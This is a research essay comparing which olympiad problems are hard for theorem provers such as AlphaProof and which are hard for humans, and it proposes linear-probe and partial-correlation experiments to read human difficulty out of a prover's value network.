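AlphaProof's largest budget, 360,000 times its smallest, raised its solve rate by 37 percentage points in number theory but only 9 in combinatorics. With two minutes of search, it solved a smaller share of problems in number theory than in algebra, but with twelve hours it solved a larger share, although the problems' difficulty for people had not changed.

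Combinatorics may be somewhat harder for people too. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of olympiad problems, puts 46 of its combinatorics problems in the hardest class but only 11 of its algebra problems. If formal-imo has a similar imbalance, human difficulty explains part of the gap between subjects, but probably not all of it. Seed-Prover's success rate fell by 24 points between the easiest and hardest positions at the IMO, whereas AlphaProof's rates for algebra and combinatorics differ by 52 points. The comparison is rough because these are different provers, but even a set with only easy algebra and only hard combinatorics would probably not produce a gap that large.

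The length of formal proofs doesn't explain the pattern either. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) lists the lengths of 20 Lean proofs. The median is about 465 lines for number theory and about 68 for algebra, yet AlphaProof solves problems in the two subjects at similar rates. Length is also a poor guide to human difficulty in this set. Problem 6 from 1981, in the hardest position, took 40 lines, while Problem 1 from 1992, in the easiest, took 480. The median proof is more than twice as long for problems in the easiest position as for those in the middle position, although only four of the 20 problems are in the easiest.

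Smaller systems also do better on algebra than on other subjects. The prover in *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) solved five IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, all of them inequalities or functional equations. Two were Problem 3s, which few contestants solve, but the prover failed on many easier problems.

### Two pairs of problems from 2024

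We can compare problems from the 2024 IMO that people found about equally hard. AlphaProof attempted the contest's five non-geometry problems. The last column of the table shows whether DeepMind's automatic translator, in a side experiment, produced a correct Lean statement of each problem. AlphaProof itself worked from statements that experts had written.

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | AlphaProof | Automatic translation |
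|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | Proved | Correct |
| 2 | Number theory | About a third | Proved | Correct |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | Not proved | Failed |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Not proved | Failed |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | Proved | Correct |

Problems 3 and 6 were both extremely hard for people. Problem 6 is about functions f on the rational numbers for which, given any x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

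f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The task is to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r), which is 2. A human solution typically starts by proving general facts about f, such as that f never takes the same value twice and that f(0) = 0, and builds on them. AlphaProof's proof instead repeatedly substitutes particular values into the two equations, splits into cases according to which equation holds, and resolves every case, establishing almost no general facts along the way. This is laborious for a contestant short of time, but a search program can keep track of very many cases.

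Problem 3 offers much less to calculate with, and there is no equation to substitute into. A sequence begins with any N positive integers, and every later term counts how often the term before it has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on. The task is to prove that the terms in odd positions, or those in even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle. In the example, the terms in even positions are all 1. Human solvers usually invent a diagram or some other way of recording the sequence before they can see why large and small numbers must alternate. Many of the intermediate facts are about what happens eventually, which takes several quantifiers to state.

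Problems 2 and 5 make up the easier pair. Problem 2 asks for which a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. AlphaProof found the key step, which is to consider divisibility by ab + 1, and the algebra after that is fairly direct. Problem 5 asks how many attempts a snail called Turbo needs to guarantee that it crosses a grid with hidden monsters. The answer is three, and the solution needs hardly any mathematical knowledge. A person can draw the grid and experiment with routes. Even experts struggled to formalize the problem in Lean, because one first has to define an attempt, what Turbo knows after each one, and a strategy that turns this knowledge into the next route.

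The two problems in each pair were nearly equally hard for humans, so unless it was luck, something other than human difficulty must explain why AlphaProof solved one and failed on the other. In both pairs, it solved the problem with equations to manipulate and failed on the one about a process or a strategy. Two pairs alone would prove little, but the results on formal-imo suggest the same pattern.

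The last column of the table suggests that the translator was one cause of AlphaProof's failures, since AlphaProof solved exactly the three problems that the translator handled correctly. A match like this would arise by chance one time in ten, so it isn't strong evidence, but the link is plausible because the translator supplied nearly all of AlphaProof's training problems and was weakest in combinatorics. AlphaProof therefore probably had few correctly stated problems about games and strategies to train on.

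Even among the problems AlphaProof solved, its results were somewhat related to human difficulty. For problems that asked for an answer, a language model first suggested 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. According to Hubert and colleagues, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest of the three. The final proofs, however, took two to three days for each problem, including the one that most contestants solved.

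Hubert and colleagues don't report the value network's scores for these problems, so we don't know what it predicted. It may have estimated a short proof for Problem 6 and a very long one for Problem 3, which would match what AlphaProof found hard but not what people did. Or it may have given the two problems similar scores, and the policy failed to find the right tactics for Problem 3.

### Are these mismatches temporary?

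Some of the mismatches may be due more to the state of the tools in 2024 than to a lasting difference between people and provers. Mathlib had few definitions for games and strategies, and later systems have solved problems that AlphaProof couldn't. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025) reports a proof of the Turbo problem seven months after the contest. The h1 system solved the whole 2026 IMO without a search tree.

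However, combinatorics was still a weak point in 2025 for Seed-Prover, a prover without tree search. It solved 7 of 14 past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72 of 85 in algebra, and only 30% of CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark. Its higher rate on the IMO problems may be partly due to selection, since most of them came from public collections of problems that somebody had already managed to formalize.

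At the 2025 IMO, the problems that provers found hard only partly matched those that humans found hard. Seed-Prover and its geometry system solved every problem except Problem 6, the hardest for humans, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that the experimental language models entered that year also missed it. But Seed-Prover finished Problem 1, nominally the easiest of its day, only after the deadline, when it had already proved Problem 3.

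A mismatch between what humans and provers find hard may be temporary, but that matters little for what a value network has learned. AlphaProof's value network learned from what AlphaProof could prove with the library available at the time, and later progress by other systems doesn't change its scores.

The students' scores are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because they depend on the time limit. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced AlphaProof's results to other Lean users, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days. More time would probably help them most on problems that are long but not mysterious, and Problem 6 may be one of these. If so, the five full scores could exaggerate its difficulty relative to Problem 3, and AlphaProof's success on it would be less surprising.

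### Human time and machine computation

Solve rates no longer measure difficulty well once a system solves nearly every problem. AlphaProof solved 99.6% of miniF2F, which leaves too few failures to compare with human difficulty. The amount of computation it uses still varies from problem to problem. Researchers have compared computation with human solving times for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. But these models have no search tree, and most of the tasks aren't proofs.

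Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website whose puzzles require both mathematics and programming. For human difficulty they took the geometric mean of the five fastest solving times. For machine cost they divided all the tokens a model generated on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. They then fitted the relation

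machine cost = a · (human time)ᵇ

to each model. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, b was 0.644, so a problem that takes people ten times as long costs the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. Human time accounted for 54% of the variation in the logarithm of the model's cost, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. For many other models the share was between 40% and 60%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that search time would grow faster with difficulty for machines than for people, which would make b greater than 1. The exponent b was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. All five exceptions were agents, in which a program calls the model repeatedly and may retry or split up the problem. Holmes and Schmitt think this may be because such agents use more of their tokens for explicit search. If so, a tree-search prover might also have an exponent above 1,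 but the five estimates are based on few problems and most are very uncertain. Nobody seems to have made a similar fit between human solving time and the number of simulations a tree-search prover runs.

Holmes and Schmitt included only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so the cost figures omit the problems it found hardest. Success rates, which fill part of this gap, fell roughly exponentially with human time. For GPT-5.4, they halved with about every four additional hours of human time. The median R² across models was 0.92, but the fit uses averages over six groups of problems, which hide the kind of disagreement that separated Problem 3 from Problem 6. Project Euler times are also imperfect, because the clock starts when the site publishes a problem, even if no one has started working on it.

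Agreement on individual tasks is usually weaker. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared the accuracy of people and small language models on deliberately obscured computer code. The rank correlations were between 0.30 and 0.47 for reasoning models and near zero for models trained for coding or for following instructions. The model that best matched people's difficulties was not the most accurate one.

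*M3Kang* (2026) found no significant correlation between the problems that models fail on and those that humans find hard. It used results from more than 68,000 contestants aged 10 to 18 on 114 problems from the Kangaroo mathematics contest, so a shortage of human data can't explain the result. Many of the problems contain pictures, and a model that misreads a picture can fail on a problem that is easy for a child. The models also have training that the children lack, particularly in olympiad-style geometry, where the models can often solve problems without the picture.

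In 2025, de Varda and colleagues compared people's response times with the length of models' written reasoning. Psychologists have since debated how to interpret cases where models and people spend more effort on the same problems. Critics questioned whether the written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that its length can account for human effort even if the reasoning isn't a faithful record. Similarly, a prover might run more simulations on problems that humans find harder, even if its search looks nothing like human thought.

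Two later experiments changed how much the models compute. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that a larger reasoning budget didn't change how well the models' effort agreed with human effort, though it tested only two models from one family. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, studied tasks that ask for the best explanation of some facts. All three models agreed better with people when the decoding method let them explore several lines of reasoning. This method is the closest any of these experiments comes to a tree search, and the result suggests that exploring alternatives can bring how much a model computes closer to human effort without any training on human judgments of difficulty.

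## Reading difficulty out of a network

No published study appears to have probed a theorem prover's critic for human difficulty. Developers instead check their critics against the prover's own results. Jain and colleagues, for example, measure how far LEVER's predictions of cost and proof length are from the values the search later produces.

*VERITAS* reports the most informative check of this kind. After five failed attempts at a whole proof, its critic uses the theorem, the attempts and Lean's verdicts to estimate the probability that a longer search will succeed. In runs with two language models, the search proved 3 of the 52 theorems with an estimate below 0.1, 12 of the 25 between 0.1 and 0.3, and 48 of the 59 above 0.3. Low estimates are partly self-fulfilling, because the search then gets only two rounds instead of ten. But other methods with full budgets proved at most two of the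 low-rated theorems in either run, so the estimates do seem to reflect what is hard for machines.

Nobody rated the same theorems by hand, and human ratings could well have differed from the critic's, especially for theorems with a faulty Lean statement. The critic classified the Lean statements of 9 theorems in one run and 12 in the other as false, and the search proved only one of them.

The tools for a direct test exist. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) applies linear probes to networks that take Lean statements and proofs as input, though to detect traces of the axiom of choice, not difficulty. The evidence on difficulty comes from language models that solve problems in ordinary language, and the best precedent for probing a value network comes from chess.

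### Two readings of one network

The simplest test correlates the value head's output for each goal with human difficulty ratings. It involves no further training, so there is nothing to overfit. A high correlation means that the values guiding the search rank goals in roughly the same order as people do.

The other test trains a linear probe on the encoder's activations instead of using the output. These activations are the internal numbers from which the network calculates both its value and its tactics. The value head reduces thousands of them to one estimate, and its training target determines which ones matter, but a probe can weight them differently.

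Suppose an encoder represents how many tactics remain for a goal and how unexpected the key step is. The value head uses only the number of tactics, while people use both and rate difficulty as 0.6 + 0.2 × tactics + unexpectedness.

| Invented goal | Tactics left | Unexpectedness | Value output | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lemma | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Long calculation | 12 | 0 | −12 | 3 |
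| Short proof with a trick | 2 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
| Long proof with a trick | 12 | 4 | −12 | 7 |

The predicted proof length correlates only 0.45 with the ratings. It can't separate the routine lemma from the short proof with a trick, although people rate them four points apart. A probe that gives the two properties weights of 0.2 and 1 reproduces the ratings exactly.

An encoder might represent unexpectedness even if the value head has no use for it, because it is probably useful to the policy. To propose good tactics, the policy has to distinguish goals that a standard tactic will close from goals that need something unusual, and in AlphaProof the policy has much more influence than the value head on what the shared encoder learns.

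If the probe predicts human difficulty but the value output doesn't, the network contains information about human difficulty that its value estimate doesn't reflect. The search may never use that information. Lugoloobi and Russell point out the same split in language models, which do badly when asked outright how difficult a problem is, even though a probe recovers human difficulty from their activations quite well.

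If the value head is close to linear, a linear probe on the same activations could copy it, so a probe that predicts the ratings worse than the value head's output does has probably been trained on too few problems. If both predict poorly, the activations may lack the information or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The ratings may also be too noisy to predict.

### Fitting a probe and catching it out

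For each problem i, let hᵢ be the list of activations and yᵢ the human difficulty. The probe predicts

ŷᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

while leaving the network itself unchanged. The second term penalizes large weights, and α sets how strongly. Some such penalty is necessary because a layer often has more activations than there are rated problems. Without one, the probe could usually fit its training ratings perfectly even if somebody had made them up.

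Only problems left out of the probe's training can therefore count as evidence. Lugoloobi and Russell divide 500 problems into five groups of 100, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested. Goals from a prover need a stricter split that keeps all the goals from one theorem in the same group. Two goals in the same proof share most of their hypotheses, so a probe trained on one could recognize the theorem in the other and repeat the theorem's rating.

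The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the problems. If there are no ties and dᵢ is the difference between a problem's predicted and actual rank among n problems, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The discussion of the noise ceiling used two invented raters who ranked five goals. The squared differences between their ranks add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Ranks suit value networks because an estimate of remaining steps and a difficulty rating have different units.

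A high ρ on unseen problems still doesn't prove that the network computes difficulty, because the probe is also trained and may have learned to compute it itself. The obvious control is to train the probe on random labels. It should then score about zero on unseen problems, and a higher score suggests a leak, such as near-duplicates on both sides of the split. Most experiments will pass this check, so passing it is little help in explaining how the probe succeeds.

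An arbitrary but learnable label is more revealing. An experimenter might assign a random number to each main symbol, so that, for example, every inequality gets a "difficulty" of 4 and every statement about divisibility gets 1. A probe could predict this label on new goals by memorizing the number for each symbol, even though nobody would say that the network had a concept of the scale. If the probe does almost as well on this label as on human difficulty, it may be predicting difficulty in the same way, by memorizing which topics have high ratings.

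Comparisons with simpler inputs serve a similar purpose. One can fit the same kind of model to a problem's length, to how often each word appears in it, or to the activations of an untrained network. Any accuracy these models reach does not require mathematical understanding.

### Human and machine difficulty in language models

Lugoloobi and Russell fitted probes to 60 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using 500 problems from each of three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. The best probes reached the correlations already mentioned, 0.88 for the American contest problems (AMC) and 0.58 for GSM8K, and 0.81 for programming problems from Codeforces. The AMC and Codeforces labels come from human results, while the GSM8K labels come from other language models.

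Model size made little difference on AMC. Even the weakest result, from a model with half a billion parameters, was 0.82. Lugoloobi and Russell's fitted curve implies that a tenfold increase in parameters closes only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score. Their scores are slightly inflated because they tried every layer and several positions in the text, then reported the best combination on the same 500 problems.

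They conclude that language models represent what people find hard better than what models find hard. The comparison between AMC and GSM8K can't establish this, because the two differ in their problems as well as in the source of their labels. The AMC set runs from questions for young pupils to questions for advanced students, so a probe can predict much of the difficulty by recognizing the kind of contest. GSM8K problems are much more alike, so ranking them takes finer distinctions. The GSM8K labels may also be noisier. Any of these differences could produce a gap between 0.88 and 0.58 even if the source of the labels had no effect.

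Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) later removed this confound in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. They measured machine difficulty by each model's own success rate over repeated attempts at each problem. They trained probes on 640 problems, chose the layer and position using another 160, and tested once on the remaining 2,975. The table shows the rank correlations for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and for GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

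| Label and predictor | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, problem length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
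| Own success, problem length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Human difficulty is still much easier to predict, so the choice of problems can't fully explain the earlier gap. Some of the remaining gap is probably noise. GPT-OSS made only five attempts at each problem, and a model with a true success rate of 80% gets all five right about a third of the time. At high effort, GPT-OSS also solves more problems, which leaves fewer differences to predict. But the Qwen models made 50 attempts at each problem, and their gap is still more than 0.2.

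Much of the headline correlation of 0.85 with human difficulty comes from vocabulary, as the word-count rows show. A model that sees only which words occur in a problem, with more weight on rare ones, already reaches 0.72 to 0.74. The network's activations add between 0.09 and 0.15 to that. For the network's own success, they add between 0.15 and 0.19. The larger gain doesn't show that the networks hold more information about their own success, because gains are harder to make near the top of the scale.

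Difficulty for a model is nevertheless distinct from difficulty for humans. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its failures better than human labels did. As reasoning effort rose, the correlation between this probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The length of the model's written reasoning, however, followed human difficulty more closely as effort rose, even on problems that the model could solve reliably. This reasoning includes false starts, so its length is more like the amount of search a prover does than the length of its finished proof. If provers behave similarly, a critic could match human ratings simply because it predicts how much search a problem will take.

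### Changes during reinforcement learning

In the original study, Lugoloobi and Russell also followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, fitting new probes after every training step. The results matter for provers because their value networks change in the same sort of training. The model's accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty on AMC stayed stable or improved, while those for machine difficulty on GSM8K lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers.

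After removing the general trend over training, they found that checkpoints with better AMC probes also had higher test accuracy, while the relation for GSM8K was negative. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of human difficulty. I would not put much weight on this evidence without the follow-up's similar pattern with reasoning effort, because it comes from a single training run and neighbouring checkpoints are almost the same network, which makes the reported significance too strong. The GSM8K labels also come from other, mostly older models, and there is no particular reason for a model to keep representing those models' weaknesses as it improves.

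### Other labels and other languages

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on DeepMath, a large set of problems with difficulty ratings. The probe's mean predictions are close to the ratings, at 2.7, 5.0, 6.8 and 9.6 for problems rated 3, 5, 7 and 9, but these means don't show how widely the individual predictions vary.

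DeepMath's difficulty ratings probably came from GPT-4o, prompted with a rating guide written for people, although Lee and colleagues describe them as manual annotations. If they did come from GPT-4o, the probe recovered one language model's ratings from another's activations. That is weak evidence about human difficulty unless someone shows that GPT-4o's ratings agree with contestants' results.

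The AMC labels don't have this problem. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used them in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* to test whether a difficulty probe depends on the language of the problem. They had GPT-5.1 translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages and kept every version of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. Across four models, average correlations were 0.80 to 0.85 for probes trained and tested in the same language, and 0.76 to 0.78 for probes tested in a different language.

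A probe that had memorized English vocabulary could not have done this, but numbers and formulas stay the same in translation, so part of the transfer may come from them. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes worked best around layer 30 within one language and around layer 16 across languages. Using the later layer across languages lowered performance by 0.18, while using the earlier layer within one language barely lowered it.

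### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe's success doesn't tell us whether the information affects what the network does. To find out, one can change the activations. Lugoloobi and Russell added a multiple of the probe's weights to them while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was working:

h′ = h + αw

A negative α lowers the probe's estimate of a problem's difficulty, and a positive α raises it. Steering with a negative α raised the model's accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, while steering with a positive α mostly lowered it.

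It isn't clear that difficulty was responsible. With α at −3, the model wrote shorter answers and more Python code. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached its length limit, while the steered one wrote a short program and got the answer. The direction may therefore control a style of answering that is associated with easy problems. Lugoloobi and Russell tested only one model this way and report no comparison with a random direction of the same size.

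Lee and colleagues show why such a comparison matters. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) whose output differed most between easy and hard problems. Strengthening the "easy" heads and weakening the "hard" ones lowered the predicted difficulty, as expected. But they had used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the effect, so they repeated the test with separate data and a new probe. In a Qwen model, the chosen heads lowered the prediction by 0.14, while randomly selected heads lowered it by 0.37. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the chosen heads lowered it by 0.65 and random ones by only 0.07. But when they tried to raise the prediction in that model, heads matched to the chosen ones only by level of activity had more than twice the effect.

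Difficulty probes can be useful without settling this question. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate the easiest MATH problems from the hardest and used it to decide how many answers a model should sample. On 500 MATH problems, their method needed 5 to 10 samples per problem instead of 40, with about the same accuracy or better. The method also stops sampling once the answers agree, so the probe explains only part of this result.

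In a prover, the causal test is more direct because the value is a function of the activations. If the value head were linear, with weights u, moving the activations by αw would change the value by α(u · w). In the invented example above, u is (−1, 0) and w is (0.2, 1), so each unit of steering towards "hard" lowers the value by 0.2. The whole effect comes from proof length, since the value head ignores unexpectedness. An experimenter could steer a real prover's activations in the same way and check whether the search selects different goals.

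### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probing AlphaZero is the closest precedent for probing a prover's critic. AlphaZero has a policy head and a value head on a shared network. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human concept in its activations must have come from the game and the training method.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts with linear probes. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and described each position with functions that a program can calculate. Some, such as scores for king safety and mobility, came from the hand-written evaluation of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player can capture the opposing queen. For a typical concept, they trained a probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000. They repeated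 this at every layer of the network and at many points in its training.

For Stockfish's overall score, the probe's r², the share of the variation it explains, exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the team's longer preprint, reports that the network reached this level after 64,000 of its million training steps. Before step 16,000, probes found almost no sign of the score. Many other concepts became readable at around step 32,000. Probes could also tell with high accuracy whether a player was in check, could take the queen or faced checkmate on the next move. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never became readable.

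Control probes on the raw board and on an untrained network did much worse for most of these concepts, and probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. So training made the concepts easier to read from the network, and the probes had not simply learned them from the position of the pieces.

Late in training, probes could read Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalances from the early layers, but much less well from the later ones. The network may use these concepts in an intermediate calculation and then discard them. For the same reason, a probe on only a prover's last layer could miss human difficulty even if earlier layers represent it.

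McGrath and colleagues also asked how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's value, v, its estimate of the result of the game. They predicted it from a list of concept scores c:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

When the only inputs were the differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled close to the values in chess books after about 128,000 steps. With broader concepts, material became important first, and king safety, mobility and threats gained substantial weight from about step 32,000. McGrath and colleagues don't report how much of the value the concepts explain overall. The result supports a resemblance between AlphaZero's evaluation and a human one but doesn't measure how close it is.

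In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search plays such exchanges out, so its evaluation doesn't need to anticipate them, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. A study of provers could likewise examine the goals on which the probe and the raters disagree most. Inequalities that `nlinarith` closes in one step would be an obvious group to look for.

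Human concepts are only part of what AlphaZero learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) finds features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and describes AlphaZero as emphasizing material less than people do.

### What carries over to provers

The chess result makes it plausible that a prover's critic could represent something like human difficulty without any human ratings, but there are good reasons to expect weaker agreement than in chess. A chess player and AlphaZero have the same moves available and the same objective, whereas a remaining-steps estimate counts only Lean tactics, which mathematicians don't work in. McGrath and colleagues' concepts also mostly describe a position rather than how hard people find it to play.

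Labels for human difficulty are hard to get. A program can quickly calculate king safety for 100,000 chess positions, but difficulty labels have to come from people, and contests have produced perhaps a few hundred suitable proof problems. With 300 problems, chance alone can produce a rank correlation of about 0.11 in either direction. A sample of that size is enough to detect a strong signal, but not to tell whether one layer or checkpoint is slightly better than another.

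NanoProof is well suited to a first experiment because it has no separate value head. Kripner and Straka give the network a goal followed by a special token that requests a value. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible values, which the prover averages to get its estimate. The probe would read the activations at the same token where the network outputs this distribution.

The released data also allow two checks. Kripner and Straka extracted 92,927 proof trees from Mathlib, which show how much of the proof remains at each goal. The critic learned to predict this number, so if a probe can't recover it, something is wrong with the setup. Kripner and Straka also rename and reorder a goal's hypotheses at random during training. Neither affects the mathematics, so a probe's difficulty estimate should barely change when an experimenter does the same.

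Reaper-1 could be used to test whether the critic's output and a probe of its encoder diverge during training. The critic counts search actions, and Wang and colleagues observed that late in reinforcement learning the model increasingly packed several proof operations into one action. The count then misses some of the work, as it does when AlphaProof's proofs use `nlinarith`. If the encoder still represents the packed steps, the output's agreement with human ratings should fall during this period, while the probe's agreement should not.

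Machine difficulty needs a label on the same theorems as human difficulty, as in the second AMC study. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) counts how many of four runs by other provers solved each theorem, which gives a simple label. Comparing probes for the human and machine labels would show which kind of difficulty is easier to read from a critic, but a fair test of human difficulty also has to remove the part that search effort explains.

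One could extend the multilingual study to provers built on pretrained language models by training a difficulty probe on problems in English and applying it, unchanged, to their Lean versions. The experiment could start with the middle layers, where transfer between languages worked best. Lean replaces the prose with symbols, so the probe could not rely on English word counts. The comparison should use only problems that originally asked for a proof. If the probe still ranked the problems well, and better than formula length or the number of quantifiers does, the critic would represent formal and informal difficulty similarly.

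## Separating human difficulty from search cost

A critic's scores could agree with human ratings simply because problems that people find hard also take the prover a long search. The test below is designed to separate human difficulty from search length. It is only a proposal, and the correlations in its worked examples are invented.

### What to record for each problem

The experimenter needs a prover whose critic anyone can run and a set of problems with human difficulty ratings. One candidate is formal-imo, the 258 past IMO problems on which Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof, since they have published the Lean statements. For each problem, the experimenter would record:

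- the root value, which is the critic's score for the whole theorem before any search, with the sign chosen so that a higher number means harder;
- human difficulty, from contest results, expert ratings or both;
- search cost, averaged over repeated runs with different random choices;
- the length of the shortest proof found;
- the length of the Lean statement;
- the subject;
- the source, including the problem's position in the contest.

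The root value has to be the estimate from before the search, because the search updates that estimate with its results. Search cost should include processor time as well as simulations, because a single tactic can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues call for closer attention to this computation.

The last four items are rival explanations. For instance, if a critic scores every combinatorics problem as hard, its scores may agree with people's across a mixed set even if it doesn't order the problems correctly within any subject.

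### Removing the part that cost explains

The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two quantities after one removes the part that a third explains. For root value V, human difficulty H and search cost C, it is

r(V,H | C) = (r_VH − r_VC · r_HC) / √((1 − r_VC²)(1 − r_HC²))

Suppose that value correlates 0.50 with human difficulty and 0.80 with search cost, and that human difficulty and search cost correlate 0.55. If cost were the only link between the critic and people, one would expect value and human difficulty to correlate 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44. The actual figure is only 0.06 higher, so the partial correlation is

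(0.50 − 0.44) / √(0.36 × 0.6975) ≈ 0.12

If value had instead correlated 0.70 with human difficulty, the partial correlation would be 0.52.

With 258 problems, the approximate 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.12 runs from about 0.00 to 0.24. Such a result would be about as consistent with no separate link between the critic's estimates and human difficulty as with a modest one. An experimenter would need about 540 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.12, but only about 86 if the true value were 0.3.

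Even a sample of 258 problems is optimistic, because search cost is known only for solved problems. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of formal-imo, or about 113 problems, with 12 TPU-hours per problem. With 113 problems, the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.30, and a small open prover would presumably solve far fewer. Assigning every unsolved problem the same maximum search cost would hide the differences in search cost among more than half the problems. Within that group, any agreement between the critic and people would then look independent of search cost. A better approach would be to use a survival model, which treats an unsolved problem's search cost as at least the budget, or to choose easier problems.

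### Noise, and removing too much

Noise in the cost measure causes the same kind of false agreement. The formula removes only the influence of the measured cost, and one run of a randomized search is a poor measure of a problem's typical cost. If every simulation has the same small chance of finding the proof, the number of simulations in a single run is typically off by a factor of about 3.6. If typical costs vary between problems by a factor of about 7, then roughly 70% of the variance in single-run costs (on a logarithmic scale) reflects real differences between problems, and the rest is due to chance.

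Suppose the critic's scores correlate 0.50 with human difficulty, but only because both are related to true search cost, so the correct partial correlation is zero. Averaging three runs per problem could still produce exactly the correlations in the example above, including the partial correlation of 0.12. The partial correlation would be about 0.24 with one run and about 0.03 with sixteen. An experimenter who averaged only three runs could therefore mistake random variation between runs for a small but real link between the critic's scores and human difficulty, independent of search cost.

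Controlling for search cost can also remove difficulty that people and provers share, such as the need for an unexpected construction. A critic that recognizes theorems needing one has learned something a mathematician would call difficulty, yet the partial correlation leaves most of it out. Suppose one property of the mathematics correlates 0.9 with value, 0.9 with search cost and 0.7 with human difficulty, and nothing else connects the three. Value and human difficulty then correlate 0.63, but their partial correlation, controlling for search cost, is only 0.26. It would be zero if search cost measured the property perfectly.

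So a partial correlation near zero doesn't prove that the critic has learned only about its own prover, nor does a positive one prove that it has learned anything from people, since a value of 0.26 can arise without any human influence.

The critic also affects the search cost. If it wrongly scores a necessary goal as hopeless, the search avoids that goal and takes longer to find the proof. To remove this effect, the experimenter can measure search cost again in a search that gives every goal the same score, as Lample and colleagues did to see how much their critic helped.

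### Matched pairs

The formula above also assumes that the three quantities are related roughly in straight lines. Comparing carefully chosen pairs of problems avoids this assumption.

In an equal-cost pair, both problems take the prover about the same amount of search, but people find one much harder. An example might be an olympiad inequality that `nlinarith` proves at once and a textbook exercise that takes just as little search. If the critic's scores track only search cost, then in about half of these pairs they should rank the problem people find harder as the harder one. If the scores have some separate link to human difficulty, this should happen more often.

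In an equal-difficulty pair, contestants did about equally well on both problems, but the prover needs far more search for one of them. A critic that follows the amount of search should score that problem as harder nearly every time, while a critic that follows human difficulty should do so only about half the time. The two pairs from the 2024 IMO were of this kind, but Hubert and colleagues did not publish root values for them.

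Pairs should also match in subject, statement length and proof length. Such pairs are scarce, but a reliable result requires many of them. With 50 equal-cost pairs, the critic would have to agree with people on at least 33 to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. A critic with a true agreement rate of 65% would reach that threshold only about half the time. With 100 pairs, the threshold is 61, and the same critic would reach it about five times in six.

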